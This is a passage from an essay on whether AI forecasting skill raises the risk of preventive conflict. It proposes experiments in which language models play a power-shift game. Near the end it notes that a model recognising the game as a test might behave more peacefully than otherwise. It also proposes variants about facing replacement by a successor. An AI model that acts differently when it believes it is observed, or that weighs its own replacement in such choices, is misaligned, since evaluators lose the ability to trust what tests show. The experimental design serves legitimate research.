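
AI systems may be better at forecasting than people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. He works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that specialised AI forecasters are at least as good as the best humans, and that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind.

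Those results mostly concern ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A system deciding whether to attack needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if it attacks and what will happen if it waits. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. Fearon similarly objects that nobody has test data on conflicts that have never occurred, so even a very capable AI would have to rely on simulations, and it would be hard to tell whether these were accurate or highly misleading. He adds that an opponent can choose its line of attack by tossing a coin, and no forecaster can predict that choice without seeing the coin.

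The balance of power also depends on human decisions. A government might seize a company's chips or pay for a new data centre, and either could matter more than a better training method. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations by predicting technical progress and have a worse record on politics and geopolitics. AI development increasingly depends on these, so forecasts are becoming less precise. AI systems could predict each other's abilities very well and still fail to predict what their owners would do.

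Sarah Kreps, in the collection she shares with Fearon and Mueller, thinks such uncertainty is the main danger, because states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would give everyone consistent expectations, and that AI itself could improve prediction. These changes would calm exaggerated fears but not well-founded ones.

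### An experiment that would test the link

Tests such as ForecastBench measure how well AI systems predict, but the systems don't have to act on their predictions. In the Nanjing experiments, the players had to act, but they knew exactly how power would shift and so had nothing to predict.

Two language models could play the Nanjing game with a random draw deciding whether the rising player will grow. Before they choose, the experimenter would show both models a forecast and tell them how often such forecasts are right. The experimenter would vary the forecasts' accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent in two versions of the game, one with an even chance of growth and one with a 75 per cent chance. With payoffs like those in the running example, the theory predicts that as accuracy rises, attacks will jump from none of the games to half of them when the chance of growth is even, and will become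 less frequent when it is 75 per cent.

Language models could play far more games than students can. A few dozen games would be enough to detect a jump from 0 to 50 per cent. If the models responded as gradually as the students did, the difference might be less than one percentage point, and detecting it would take tens of thousands of games in each condition. The experimenter would have to vary the numbers and the wording, because repeating an identical situation with one model would add little information.

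Other versions could test the conditions that seem most specific to AI systems. Some pairs could be copies of one model, and others could be models from different developers. Some players could learn that a successor would replace them halfway through, and the game could vary whether they had a stake in how the successor did. A longer game could add growth in small steps and let players see either six or seven periods ahead, because in the running example that one extra period can turn lasting peace into an immediate attack.

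In a more demanding version, each player's chance of winning would depend on a later model's score on a set of tasks instead of a random draw, and the players would have to predict the scores themselves before deciding whether to fight. This would test whether models can forecast how much other models will improve, and whether those that forecast best attack more often. It would not show how a system behaves when its own survival is at stake, and a model that recognised the game as a test might play more peacefully than it would otherwise.
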